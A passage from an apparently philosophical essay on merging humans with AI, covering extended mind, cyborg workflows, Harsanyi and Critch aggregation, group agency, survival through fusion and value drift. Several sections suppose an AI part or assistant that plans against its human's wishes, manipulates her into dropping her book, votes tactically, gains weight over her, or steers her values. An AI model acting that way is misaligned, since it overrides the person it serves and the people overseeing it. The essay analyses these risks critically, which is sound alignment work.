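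| Condition | Otto's notebook | Ruth's assistant after the update |
|---|---|---|
| The person relies on it constantly | Yes | Yes |
| The person can easily get at what it holds | Yes | Yes, while she pays and the service is running |
| The person accepts what it provides automatically | Yes | Yes, since she rarely checks |
| The contents are there because the person accepted them in the past | Yes, he wrote them | True of the facts she told it, but not of the new model's judgement |

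Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth condition was necessary, because people also pick up beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. The condition hardly matters for a notebook, but it decides Ruth's case. If it isn't necessary, the new model becomes part of her mind as soon as she starts trusting it, and a company can alter her mind while she is asleep. If it is necessary, her stored notes may be part of her mind, but the judgement used to turn them into letters and advice is not.

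Both answers are uncomfortable for the company. If the assistant is part of Ruth's mind, replacing the model is closer to surgery than to a software update, and the company should ask her first. If it is an outside tool, she trusts it far more than she should trust something that can change overnight. In either case, she needs to know what has changed and have some way to refuse the change.

The third condition also causes a problem for oversight. Otto can safely accept whatever he reads in his notebook because nobody else writes in it. If a malicious neighbour changed 53rd Street to 51st, he would walk to the wrong place without questioning the address. The automatic trust that makes a tool part of someone's mind also stops them from checking it, so an AI system can't fully be both part of Ruth's mind and something she oversees.

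Clark has generally placed the person at the centre of an extended mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his view that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element", but argues that the internet makes the reverse possible, with a machine at the centre and people as its extensions. For example, an insurance company's AI system might handle every claim itself and send a human only the photographs it can't interpret.

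He remains fairly hopeful. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, he argues that the long history of hybrid thinking should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI, and he wants people to get better at judging when to trust it. This is good advice, though it is harder to follow with a tool whose reliability may change from one day to the next.

### Cyborgs without surgery

In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed a way of working in which a person is meant to supply the aims and judgement while a language model extends the person's thinking. They wanted to speed up alignment research without handing it to AI agents that pursue their own goals. They therefore favoured base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. The model writes several continuations of a passage, and the person picks one,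 edits it, and asks for more, or goes back and tries another branch.

The person contributes very little information this way, but it can be enough to steer the text. Choosing one of eight continuations supplies three bits. Someone who makes 100 such choices among fifty-word passages produces a 5,000-word text and supplies 300 bits, which is enough to select one text from about 10⁹⁰ possible ones. This is another reason to doubt that people need to send megabits per second to steer an AI system.

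They do, however, need to know what they are aiming for. A person who can choose only among the model's suggestions may never see the option they would have liked best, and after many choices their taste may have moved towards the model's. Kees and janus also recognised that their methods could make AI more powerful as easily as they could make it safe. Most people now use models that companies have trained as assistants or agents, which are less neutral than a base model.

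Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar expected arrangements like this to work for a limited time. In *Cyborg Periods* (2023), they argued that each field of work tends to pass through a stage when people are best, then a stage when people with AI beat either alone, and finally a stage when AI does better without people. If *H*, *A* and *C* are the performance of the human, the AI and the combination, the middle stage, or cyborg period, lasts as long as:

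*C* > max(*H*, *A*)

Chess went through these stages fairly quickly. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Today a player who overrules a top engine usually makes a worse move. Other fields will reach each stage at different times, so people might still be useful partners in diplomacy long after they stop being useful in programming. The cyborg period may be the best time to work on alignment, because AI systems are already very helpful but still need people.

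Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, the person or the AI. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than the person alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews. They did better on creative work, though few of the experiments involved it.

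The obvious explanation is that people who know a task well can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who know it less well overrule the AI when it is right. If so, cyborg periods end partly because people can no longer judge the AI. But the experiments are dated, because most of them tested older systems that gave a single recommendation and that people could not argue with or ask for an explanation.

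Conversation hasn't always helped, though. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Working alone, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. The people using the models often left out symptoms or overlooked the right condition when it appeared in the model's responses.

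This partly supports Musk's view, since information was lost between the person and the machine. But a faster channel wouldn't have fixed the problem, because people left out details they didn't know were important. A model that asked better questions might have fixed it. Newer models are much more capable, so people should achieve more with them, but to be worthwhile, the combination must also outperform a more capable model working alone.

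The trial of editable rules by Chen and colleagues is more encouraging, because participants could add information the model lacked. Ruth had the same advantage in her first year with the assistant, when she could add what she knew about her brother. Ten years later, the assistant has drafted most of what she and her brother have said to each other, so she may have to ask it how he is.

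## Whose aims a merged agent pursues

Musk expects merging with AI to speed up communication and also to solve the control problem, provided that everyone who wants to merge can. In a 2016 interview that *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* quotes, he said the reason is that "we are the AI collectively". This would leave no separate machine to become a dictator.

He is right only if the merged agent wants what people want. The obvious objection takes the form of a dilemma:

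1. Before the merger, the AI part either has aims of its own or it doesn't.
2. If it has, they may conflict with the person's aims, and somebody still has to bring the two into line. The alignment problem has moved inside the merged agent.
3. If it hasn't, it is a tool that does what the person directs. Somebody must then have worked out how to build a powerful AI system that reliably stays a tool, so they solved the alignment problem before the merger.
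4. Either way, the merger doesn't solve it.

An AI system has aims in this sense if it steers towards certain results in many circumstances and finds ways around obstacles, whether or not it feels desire.

### An AI part with aims and one without

Parts with different aims don't always make a bad whole. Most people sometimes want both to sleep and to finish a chapter, and they manage. Those desires can't plan against each other, but a capable AI part could study a person's desires, predict when they will be weakest and arrange circumstances to thwart them. Conflict between the parts is therefore a serious worry if the AI part plans well, and a slight one if it only has simple biases, like a phone keyboard that suggests common words more often.

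A tool without aims is a better option than the dilemma suggests. It may be much easier to build a safe tool than a safe agent, since the person using the tool would do the planning. But the safety would come from how engineers built the tool, so it would be just as safe outside the person's brain as implanted in it.

It is also hard to keep a powerful tool free of aims. If Ruth asks for a plan to make peace with her brother, she specifies the goal, but the system decides many of the details, such as how much she should apologise and whether to mention money. If its decisions consistently favour one approach, that tendency works much like an aim, though nobody chose it.

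So an AI part may not fit neatly on either side of the dilemma. This suggests the best reply, which is that aims may form during the union rather than before it. Two friends who start a magazine often end up wanting things for it that neither had in mind. An AI part might likewise begin with abilities and hardly any settled aims, and acquire its aims by living with a person. It would bring no rival aims into the merger, but it wouldn't be a finished tool either. Shear's organic alignment relies on a similar hope.

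This escapes the dilemma as stated, but the AI part's aims would depend on how it learned. If it learned to repeat whatever left the person satisfied, it might change what satisfies her, as Alice's assistant did. Somebody must choose the learning rule before the union begins, so part of the alignment problem still has to be addressed beforehand.

The AI part of a merged agent may be easier to align. Parents don't specify their children's aims, and most children turn out reasonably well. But children inherit much of their nature from their parents and stay weaker than them for many years, which leaves time to correct mistakes. The comparison is most convincing for an AI part that starts weak and grows slowly, which few people who want to merge with AI have in mind.

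### Adding two sets of aims together

Suppose the two parts keep different aims but have to act as one. The merged agent then needs some rule for combining what they want. The economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known result about such rules in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He was thinking of a society and its members, but the mathematics applies equally to a whole with two parts. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with very little algebra. For a merged agent, the assumptions are:

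- Each part ranks gambles in the consistent way that expected utility theory requires. For example, if it prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both doesn't change its preference.
- The whole also ranks gambles in this way.
- If a gamble is at least as good as another for both parts, it is at least as good for the whole. If it is also better for one part, it is better for the whole.

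Expected utility theory turns preferences into numbers using gambles. Each part's best outcome gets a utility of 1 and its worst gets 0. If the human part is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of its best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of its worst, the outcome has a utility of 0.7 for that part.

The whole needs a scale too. Let it be 1 when both parts get their best and 0 when both get their worst. Call its value *w* when the human part gets its best and the AI part its worst, and *v* when it is the other way round. Now suppose the human part gets something worth *h* to it while the AI part gets something worth *a*. The value of this to the whole, *x*, follows in three steps:

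1. If the human part gets its *h* and the AI part gets its worst, the value to the whole is *wh*. The human part would accept a chance *h* of its best instead, and the AI part gets its worst in either case. By the same reasoning, giving the AI part its *a* and the human part its worst is worth *va*.
2. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both parts what they would get in the outcome and tails gives both their worst. In the other, heads gives only the human part its share and tails gives only the AI part its share. Each part has the same chances in both tosses, so the whole must value them equally.
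3. The toss that treats both parts alike is worth ½*x*, and the toss that favours one at a time is worth ½*wh* + ½*va*. Therefore:

**x = wh + va**

The whole has to behave as if it were taking a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. When both parts get their best outcome, *x* is 1, so the two weights add up to 1. The assumptions don't determine the human part's weight.

The choice of weights matters a great deal. Suppose Ruth has merged with an AI system whose aim is to get more computing power, and the merged agent has savings to spend.

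| Use of the savings | Utility for the human part | Utility for the AI part |
|---|---|---|
| A year off work to write the book | 1 | 0 |
| New computing hardware | 0 | 1 |
| A few months off and some hardware | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The merged agent gives Ruth her year if the human part's weight is above 0.6, compromises if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and spends everything on hardware if it is below 0.4. All of these choices satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions.

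Giving members equal weights requires a further principle. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, add an anonymity axiom, under which it makes no difference who has which utility. They also point out that Harsanyi's original assumption about agreement was weaker and allowed negative weights, so the merged agent might count a member's loss as a gain. The stronger assumption used here rules this out.

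Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive a common scale from the principle of impartiality that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle is hard to reject for two people, but applying it to a person and an AI part assumes that the AI part has well-being and that somebody can compare it with the person's. If the AI part has no well-being, impartiality gives no reason to count its aims. If it does, we also need to know how many beings to count. If Ruth merged with nine copies of the same model and each copy counted separately, she would have only a tenth of the weight.

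The weights don't matter if both parts want exactly the same things, because every choice of weights then leads to the same decisions. Those who favour merging presumably hope for this, but two parts want exactly the same things only if some person or process has already aligned them.

A part can also gain influence by modifying the other parts instead of the weights. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to an AI system that serves many people, raises the worry that some of them would modify others to make the total more favourable to themselves. This would be easier inside a merged agent because the parts already have access to each other. If the AI part could make Ruth lose interest in the book, the merged agent would buy hardware no matter how much weight her preferences had.

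### How the better predictor gains control

Harsanyi's result takes the probabilities as given, but a person and an AI system would often disagree about them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens when two parties with different beliefs build a machine to act for both. The parties want its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, with each judging by its own beliefs.

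Critch proved that such a policy generally can't keep fixed weights. The machine has to multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed. If *H* and *A* stand for the human and the AI, and *o* for the observations, the human's share of the total weight becomes:

w_H·P_H(o) / [w_H·P_H(o) + w_A·P_A(o)]

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but it also determines whose wishes count. Critch's example shows why both parties would agree to it. Two people own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. One is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the other is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicts the colour correctly,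 each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this bet, which a robot with fixed weights can't carry out.

Now suppose Ruth and the AI part start with equal weights. Ruth assigns a probability of 0.6 to each event that occurs, and the AI part assigns 0.9. Each event multiplies the ratio of the AI part's weight to hers by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After *n* events, her share of the total weight is 1/(1 + 1.5ⁿ).

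| Events observed | Ruth's weight | AI part's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 12% | 88% |
| 10 | 2% | 98% |

With the savings in the earlier example, the merged agent would compromise at first, then spend everything on hardware after two events. This could happen without Ruth being wrong about anything. She thought each event was more likely than not, and both happened.

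The rule rewards accuracy, though, not confidence. If only six of the ten events had occurred, the AI part's 0.9 would have been much too high, and Ruth's weight would have risen to about 96 per cent. But anyone who merges with an AI system to become more intelligent presumably expects it to predict better than they do.

The shift doesn't occur if the two parts share the same beliefs. They then give every observation the same probability, so the weights don't change and Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's. It also doesn't occur if they disagree only about things that the merged agent never observes. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. A sensible person who learned that the AI part predicted better would probably adopt its forecasts, which would stop her weight from falling. She would then also rely on the AI part to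 predict what her choices would lead to.

She could also insist on fixed weights. Critch shows that the parties would then pass up bets that both want to make, but it is debatable how much they would lose. In the cake example, each owner expects 27 only because they disagree, and they can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, the bet gives each of them 15 on average, compared with 20 from sharing. Whatever the true chance of red, at least one owner does worse on average than by sharing. The bet looks good to both sides because at least one of them is mistaken, which makes it a poor reason for a person to risk her influence over her own future.

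Critch also doesn't claim that Pareto optimality makes an agreement fair. A policy that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal. The model treats the machine as separate from its surroundings and places both parties outside it, so it applies better to parties designing a merger than to parties who have already merged.

Critch remarks that many people feel they can discover the answers to moral questions by observing the world. If a mind contained several outlooks and shifted weight among them in this way, the shift might feel from the inside like "finding an answer". This is particularly unsettling for a merged agent, which would come to favor the hardware over Ruth's book and might remember the change as growing up.

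### When the whole disagrees with every part

Harsanyi and Critch both derive the whole's aims from those of its parts. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent whose view on a question doesn't follow from its members' views on that question. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells an example of Pettit's in which three employees decide whether to give up some pay for a safety measure. Each will agree if she thinks the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

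| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three employees reject the measure. Yet a majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the measure would work, and a majority thinks the loss is bearable. The group contradicts its own reasons if it votes directly on the measure, but if it votes on each reason and follows the results, it accepts a measure that every member rejects.

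Groups with lasting purposes can't ignore such contradictions, because people will hold them to what they decided before. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit argues that these groups have to make their views rational as a whole, even when those views then differ from what the members think. He concludes that such groups are agents, and even persons, in their own right.

Pettit's account helps the defenders of merging in one way. The dilemma about the AI part assumed that aims must belong to one part or the other, but Pettit describes how a whole could reach conclusions that belong to neither. A merger of one person and one AI system would have no majorities, but Musk imagines very many people merging, and an AI part may itself contain several models.

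However, it also makes the safety of a merged agent harder to establish. Suppose engineers had checked every part and found that each would refuse to deceive the public. The merged agent might still do so if one part believed the public was in danger, another believed a lie would calm people, and enough of the other parts agreed with each belief. Somebody would have to examine the merged agent's aims as well as those of its parts.

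Some dispute that the example reveals group minds. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test and finds no break between a group's attitudes and its members'. On this account, the dilemma shows only that people expect more consistency from individuals than from majority voting, which is a problem for those who design institutions. Members can also vote tactically. Employee A, who accepts two of the reasons, can pretend to reject one of them to block the measure. An AI part that predicted the others' votes would be very good at this, and the merged agent's "own" view might then be the view of the part that is best at voting tactically. Either way, asking each part what it wants wouldn't reliably reveal what the whole will do.

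### The human part may have several aims of its own

The account so far assumes that the human part has one set of aims, which a merger gives more or less weight. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, doubt that people have a single set of aims. In their simple model, a person consists of parts that want different things, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure for turning the parts' wishes into action. Ruth at thirty-four wanted to finish her book, earn more, and have her evenings free. What she did each day depended on how the conflict among these wishes happened to resolve.

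An AI system that is supposed to want what Ruth wants could therefore aim at different things, and Kulveit and Hadshar see trouble with each:

- **Her decisions.** The system follows whatever her inner procedure produces. If she asks for help to become more productive, it might make her stop caring about friends, sport and art, since this would leave more attention for work.
- **Her separate wishes.** The system works out a better bargain among the parts than she could. Asked to book a holiday for her and her partner, it might conclude that she would leave him if she thought for longer, and choose somewhere dreadful to hasten the quarrel.
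- **Everything at once.** The system learns a model of the whole person and extends it. The result may then depend on which of her wishes were easiest to represent.

A merger gives the AI part a say in which of Ruth's conflicting wishes prevails. Suppose Ruth has half the weight in the merged agent, split equally between her wish to write and her wish for money. If the AI part also aims to get money, for hardware, then three-quarters of the weight favors money. The merged agent pursues money over the book, even though Ruth formally keeps her half of the weight. She might not feel defeated, because part of her did want the money.

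They object to Critch's result on the same basis, calling it "somewhat cruel", though they welcome it as a partial solution. A part of someone's mind with limited resources can use them to predict the world or to work out what it values. Parts with simple values, such as having more money, have more resources left for prediction. These parts would predict better and gain weight, while parts that care about things that are hard to define, such as a good book about a small town, would lose it.

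Charlie Steiner, in a comment on the essay, is less worried. He thinks there are many acceptable ways to reconcile a person's wishes, and that it is enough to build a reasoning process people can trust by their own standards. Kulveit answered that he worried less about having several answers than about setting up a process without understanding it. He would trust people to deliberate for thousands of years, but not a series of ever more powerful language models. On this view, it matters a great deal whether human deliberation or something the AI part brought with it would settle the conflicts among Ruth's wishes.

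People with conflicting wishes can still have aims worth protecting. Ruth is torn about her evenings, but no part of her wants her brother to come to harm. A merged agent has a clear standard to meet when a person's wishes are consistent, but when they conflict, an instruction to serve "the human's aims" leaves a lot for somebody to decide.

### Whether the person survives

Chalmers hoped that integration would let people avoid extinction. That hope assumes that the person who enters the merger still exists afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) discusses the closest imaginary case, in which two people fall unconscious, their bodies grow into one, and one person wakes up. That person could seem to remember both lives from the inside.

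Their desires would be harder to combine. Parfit supposed that compatible desires would coexist, so that someone who intends to visit Venice and someone who intends to visit Padua would become one person who intends to visit both. Opposite desires of equal strength would cancel out. A Labour voter who hates red hair and a Conservative who loves it would become a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair. The stronger of two opposite desires would survive in a weaker form.

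Parfit thought fusion was neither clearly survival nor clearly death. He argued that many people welcome treatments that change some of their desires, and that only the very self-satisfied would call such a change dying. Someone about to fuse could also choose a partner as carefully as people choose whom to marry, perhaps after a "trial fusion". Parfit held that what matters in survival is how strongly a later person's memories, intentions and character connect with the earlier person's, which can be a matter of degree. Uzquiano's *What Matters in Survival* describes what matters, for Parfit, as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause.

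Others think that fusion must have a definite outcome. Pruss (2018) considers several possibilities, including that one of the two people continues, though nobody can tell which; that there was only ever one person, in two places at once; and that fusion ends the person and creates a new one. Pruss objects that under the second possibility, whether two people are distinct today depends on whether they will fuse in future, which is absurd. Grant Gillett raised the more basic doubt that fusion is hard even to imagine. Parfit (1987) replied that imaginary cases were meant to reveal what people believe about themselves, not what words mean.

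The comparison with marriage is the weakest part of Parfit's case when the partner is an AI system. Ruth could spend ten years getting to know the assistant before merging with it, but its maker might replace the model the following week. Two human partners also have desires of roughly similar strength. If the AI part pursued its aims far more steadily than any person does, very few of Ruth's aims would remain after conflicting desires cancelled out.

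The philosopher Susan Schneider is more pessimistic than Parfit. Futurism's *Scientist* reports that she described merging as possible "suicide for the human mind". In *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Whether the customer survives depends on what a person is:

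| Theory | What a person is | What Merge would do |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-based materialism | A particular brain and body | End the person's life |
| Dualism | A soul or other immaterial thing | Preserve the person only if the soul stays |
| Psychological theories | Continuing memories, beliefs and character | Perhaps preserve the person, if these continue |
| No-self view | Nothing that lasts | Nothing to worry about, since nobody was there to survive |

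People who expect to survive usually think of the mind as a program that could run on different hardware. Turner and Schneider object that a program is an abstract list of instructions, like an equation, whereas minds exist in time and make things happen. This objection isn't conclusive, because a defender can say that the mind is a particular run of the program, which also takes time and makes things happen. But if a company could run the program twice, two people would have an equal claim to be Ruth, a problem Turner and Schneider mention elsewhere.

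Consciousness is a separate question. Schneider warns in Nautilus that if chips can't support it, someone who replaced the relevant parts of their brain with them would become a "zombie", behaving as before with no inner life. She thinks researchers could test this by replacing a small part of a patient's brain and asking what the patient still experiences. The patient's report would be weaker evidence if a chip could produce the same words without the experience. No such test could settle identity, because a perfect copy of Ruth would also sincerely say that she was Ruth. Turner and Schneider therefore recommend "metaphysical humility", and want regulators to require sellers to disclose the dispute to customers, as they must disclose medical risks.

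Most actual implants add to the brain without replacing any of it, so none of these theories implies that they kill anyone. It is harder to say how much replacement would be dangerous. Schneider told The Next Web (2019) that a few chips would do no great harm, but that drawing the line at 15 or 75 per cent of the brain's neurons would be arbitrary. She takes this as a reason for caution. It could equally support Parfit's view that survival has degrees, in which case there is no hidden threshold to cross by accident, and Ruth can ask how much of herself would continue.

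Turner and Schneider discuss the narrative view, a version of the psychological theory that is relevant to Ruth even without an implant. On this view, a person remains the same person partly by making sense of their life as a story. Devices that record and organize a life can help with this, or they can take it over, so that the story becomes a biography by someone else. Ruth's assistant already keeps her records and writes to her brother for her. If it also explained how she came to leave teaching, she might accept the explanation as her own memory.

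A person could survive a merger without staying in control. Ruth might wake with every memory intact and recognise herself completely, while her aims carried 2 per cent of the weight in what she did next. Or, if the brain-based theory is true, she might be dead while the merged agent still acted on her aims, finishing her book and telephoning her brother every Sunday. Someone who merges to live longer has reason to fear the second outcome, but it is in the first that Musk's promise that merging would solve the control problem fails.

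## Value drift and legitimate changes of value

Ruth could simply stop having the aims she had at thirty-four, even if she never merges with her assistant. Critics of co-adaptation call this value drift. But people who never use a computer also change what they care about, and many are better for it, so the criticism depends on how drift differs from other changes in values.

### What counts as drift

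For a change to count as value drift, four things have to be true:

1. The person has changed what they want for its own sake, and not only what they believe or how they pursue it.
2. The change lasts. A craving that passes by morning doesn't count.
3. They didn't choose it.
4. They weren't responding to good reasons.

Many people use "value drift" more broadly. *Value Drift*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, applies it to changes in the goals of people and AI systems generally. *A model of value drift*, which is about when philanthropists should give their money away, counts growth in wisdom as drift along with the erosion of values, so drift in this broader sense is often welcome.

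If Ruth drops her book because another historian has just published a better one, her values haven't changed. She still wants the town to have its history, and she has learned that it now does. If she writes to her brother instead of visiting because letters start fewer quarrels, she may only have changed how she stays close to him. But she may also have come to want a quiet life and stopped minding whether they are close. In that case her values have changed, even though she sends the same letters.

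A commenter on *The EA movement's values are drifting. You're allowed to stay* notes that observers can't separate values from beliefs by watching behaviour, even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose an evening of paid work is worth 10 to Ruth, and she works on her book instead only if the chance of publication multiplied by the value of a published book is greater than 10. At thirty-four she puts the chance at 0.2 and the value at 100, which gives 20, so she works on the book. Ten years later the result is 5, so she does paid work. She may have lost hope, so that the chance is now 0.05, or lost interest, so that the value is now 25. Her evenings look the same either way. A guaranteed contract would help to tell the two apart, because it would be worth 100 to Ruth if she had lost hope and only 25 if she had lost interest. But this test depends on another belief, because it works only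 if she believes the guarantee.

Moral growth can also be lasting and unplanned, but it responds to good reasons. Ruth's decision to give up meat is an example if the argument that persuaded her was sound. Growth can also refine a value, as when someone who thought honesty meant never saying anything false realizes that a true but misleading remark can be dishonest.

The assistant's own values may also drift, for example when it learns to interpret its goals differently. This is a separate problem, but each kind of drift can hide the other. If Ruth and the assistant both came to care less about her brother at the same rate, they would agree throughout, and anyone who measured only their agreement would miss both changes.

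### Why change alone is not the problem

People can't live their whole lives by the values they had as children, and even adults change a little when they form an attitude to a situation that is new to them. Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* starts from this observation. Its argument, which also appears in the workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, has three premises: human values can change, some of these changes are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems increasingly affect how people's values change. A change is legitimate if it comes about in a way that gives the new values authority.

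Some people reply that deep values never change. On this view, Ruth always wanted contentment and only found a new way to get it. Ammann answers that one can always think up a deeper value that stayed fixed, so the theory would fit any life without explaining it.

Ammann concludes that AI systems could go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. The first involves "performative power", a system's power to change the people it makes predictions about. The second involves "value collapse", in which rich values shrink to simpler ones. An assistant that held Ruth to everything she told it in the first week might have saved her book, but it would also have kept her eating meat. This would be a small case of lock-in, in which present values or beliefs become fixed and are unlikely to be corrected later.

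### Asking the earlier self or the later one

Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella weighs the chance of rain against how much they mind getting wet. *Choosing for changing selves I*, an essay on a Cardiff University blog, contrasts this with deciding whether to have a child. Having a child may change what the parent cares about, so it is unclear whether their present or future values should count.

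Parfit imagined a case that favours the earlier values. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century expects to inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he begs her to in middle age. It is easy to feel that she should keep the promise.

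But suppose the young man's parents had taught him to despise his Jewish neighbours, and he made his wife promise never to let him befriend one. At fifty he has Jewish friends and is ashamed of what he used to be. His younger self's disapproval seems not to matter. The two cases have the same form, so something other than the earlier self's approval must explain why they feel different.

Approval in small steps doesn't work either. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very reluctant. But after one pill, he would have slightly less reason to refuse the next. If each pill removed 1 per cent of his remaining reluctance, he could approve of every pill and still lose half his reluctance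 after about seventy.

Asking the later self seems fairer in one respect, since the later self has to live with the result, but a thorough enough brainwashing always passes this test. Ammann imagines Elsa, who joins a cult that venerates jazz. The cult uses coercion and drugs to make her love jazz, and her later approval is evidence only that these methods worked.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how preferences can change without anyone manipulating them. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. People likewise stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing the change, and Elster called the result an adaptive preference. He distinguished this from the case of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less, and also from learning. Someone who moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned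 what cities offer, in which case the preference should survive a move back. If it reverses after they return, it was only following their circumstances. This test is imperfect, because a mere habit might also survive the move, but it is harder to rig because it doesn't rely on anyone's approval.

### Informed reflection

A more promising test is whether the person would approve of the change after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. Elsa might well be appalled to learn how the cult had influenced her. The young bigot might give up his prejudice if he learned what his neighbours were really like.

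The hard case comes from L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), which argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Someone without children can read every study of parenthood and still not know what it would be like for them. Only people whom the experience has already changed have that information.

Suppose two sisters want much the same things at thirty, and then one has children and the other doesn't. At fifty, each knows the facts, thinks hard, and prefers her own life. Both lives pass the test of informed reflection, and that may be the right result. But they pass partly because each sister weighs the facts by values that her own life gave her, and a cult member might likewise judge the cult by values it instilled. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to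 discover what the new life is like. That may help someone who knows a choice is coming, but Ruth never faced one.

There is also the practical problem that Ruth thinks things over by talking to her assistant, so the assistant would be choosing the facts she uses to reflect on its influence.

### The quality of the process

Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how it came about, regardless of the result. Daniel, like Elsa, ends up loving jazz. He fell asleep at a concert, suspected he was missing something, and spent several weeks listening closely until he came to love it. He directed the process and could have stopped at any point. Finley, whose recommendation feed kept showing jazz videos, falls somewhere between Daniel and Elsa. Nobody coerced Finley, but the feed served a company's interests and may have made it harder to stop and think.

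Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) explains how Daniel can be rational even though he can't yet appreciate what he is working towards. He acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a value he expects to understand better later. An aspiring jazz lover knows his present reasons are inadequate and keeps listening to get better ones.

Having a child is also a problem for this test, because nobody can stop halfway. One of Ammann's readers compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge where it would be dangerous to stop in the middle. Perhaps it is enough that the person freely chooses to start. Ammann also accepts that the test would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, though many people would press it.

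A more worrying case is an adviser who never lies, answers every question and lets clients leave whenever they like, but volunteers only the true considerations that favour buying more advice. The client chooses each step for sound but incomplete reasons. The problem is that the adviser would have recommended more advice even if the full set of reasons had weighed against it. A good surgeon who recommends an operation, by contrast, would have advised against it if the scan had been clear.

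The process test is still defensible if it requires that the person was free to stop or redirect the change, or at least to refuse it at the start, and that the influence on them depended on the reasons. Informed reflection is a useful second check, provided that whoever caused the change doesn't also supply the information. A change that passes both can still lead to bad values, because people can come to accept a cruel ideology through free and careful reading.

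### A taste for what the assistant does well

Ruth's assistant is excellent at letters, shopping and investments. It is little help with her book, because most of the town's records are on paper in a county archive, and it can't visit her brother for her. Suppose it never lies to her or nags her, but makes some things easier every week and leaves others as hard as they were. Ruth does more of the easy things and comes to value what she has chosen, like the people in the experiments on choice that Kanwal and Tran collected. After ten years, she wants what the assistant is good at providing.

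| | Giving up meat | Giving up the book | Preferring messages to visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would she have approved at thirty-four? | Probably not | No | No, she wanted more time for him |
| Does she approve at forty-four? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would she approve on informed reflection? | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Could she have stopped? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the influence depend on the reasons? | Yes, if the assistant argued fairly | No | No |

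Giving up meat looks legitimate, even though the younger Ruth might have disliked it. The other two changes fail the test in the last row. The assistant drew her time towards whatever it did well, and would have done so no matter how much the book or her brother mattered. Both are drift, even though nobody deceived her or meant them to happen. Her freedom to stop did little to protect her, because she never reached a point where she had to decide.

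Elster's check would help show why Ruth lost interest in the book. Suppose she had a year's paid leave and a scanned copy of the archive. If she goes back to the book, she probably lost interest because it had seemed out of reach. If she spends the year on something else and is glad of it, she may have outgrown the book.

### Hanson's objection

A colleague of Ruth's with no assistant might also have drifted, giving up a book over the same ten years because of a long commute. The economist Robin Hanson thinks whole societies drift in much the same way. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says people's values about work, family, death and international relations have changed greatly. He says these changes typically come at the end of a fight between factions, and the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be happy with the outcome. Hanson asks how far anyone can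 trust those stories.

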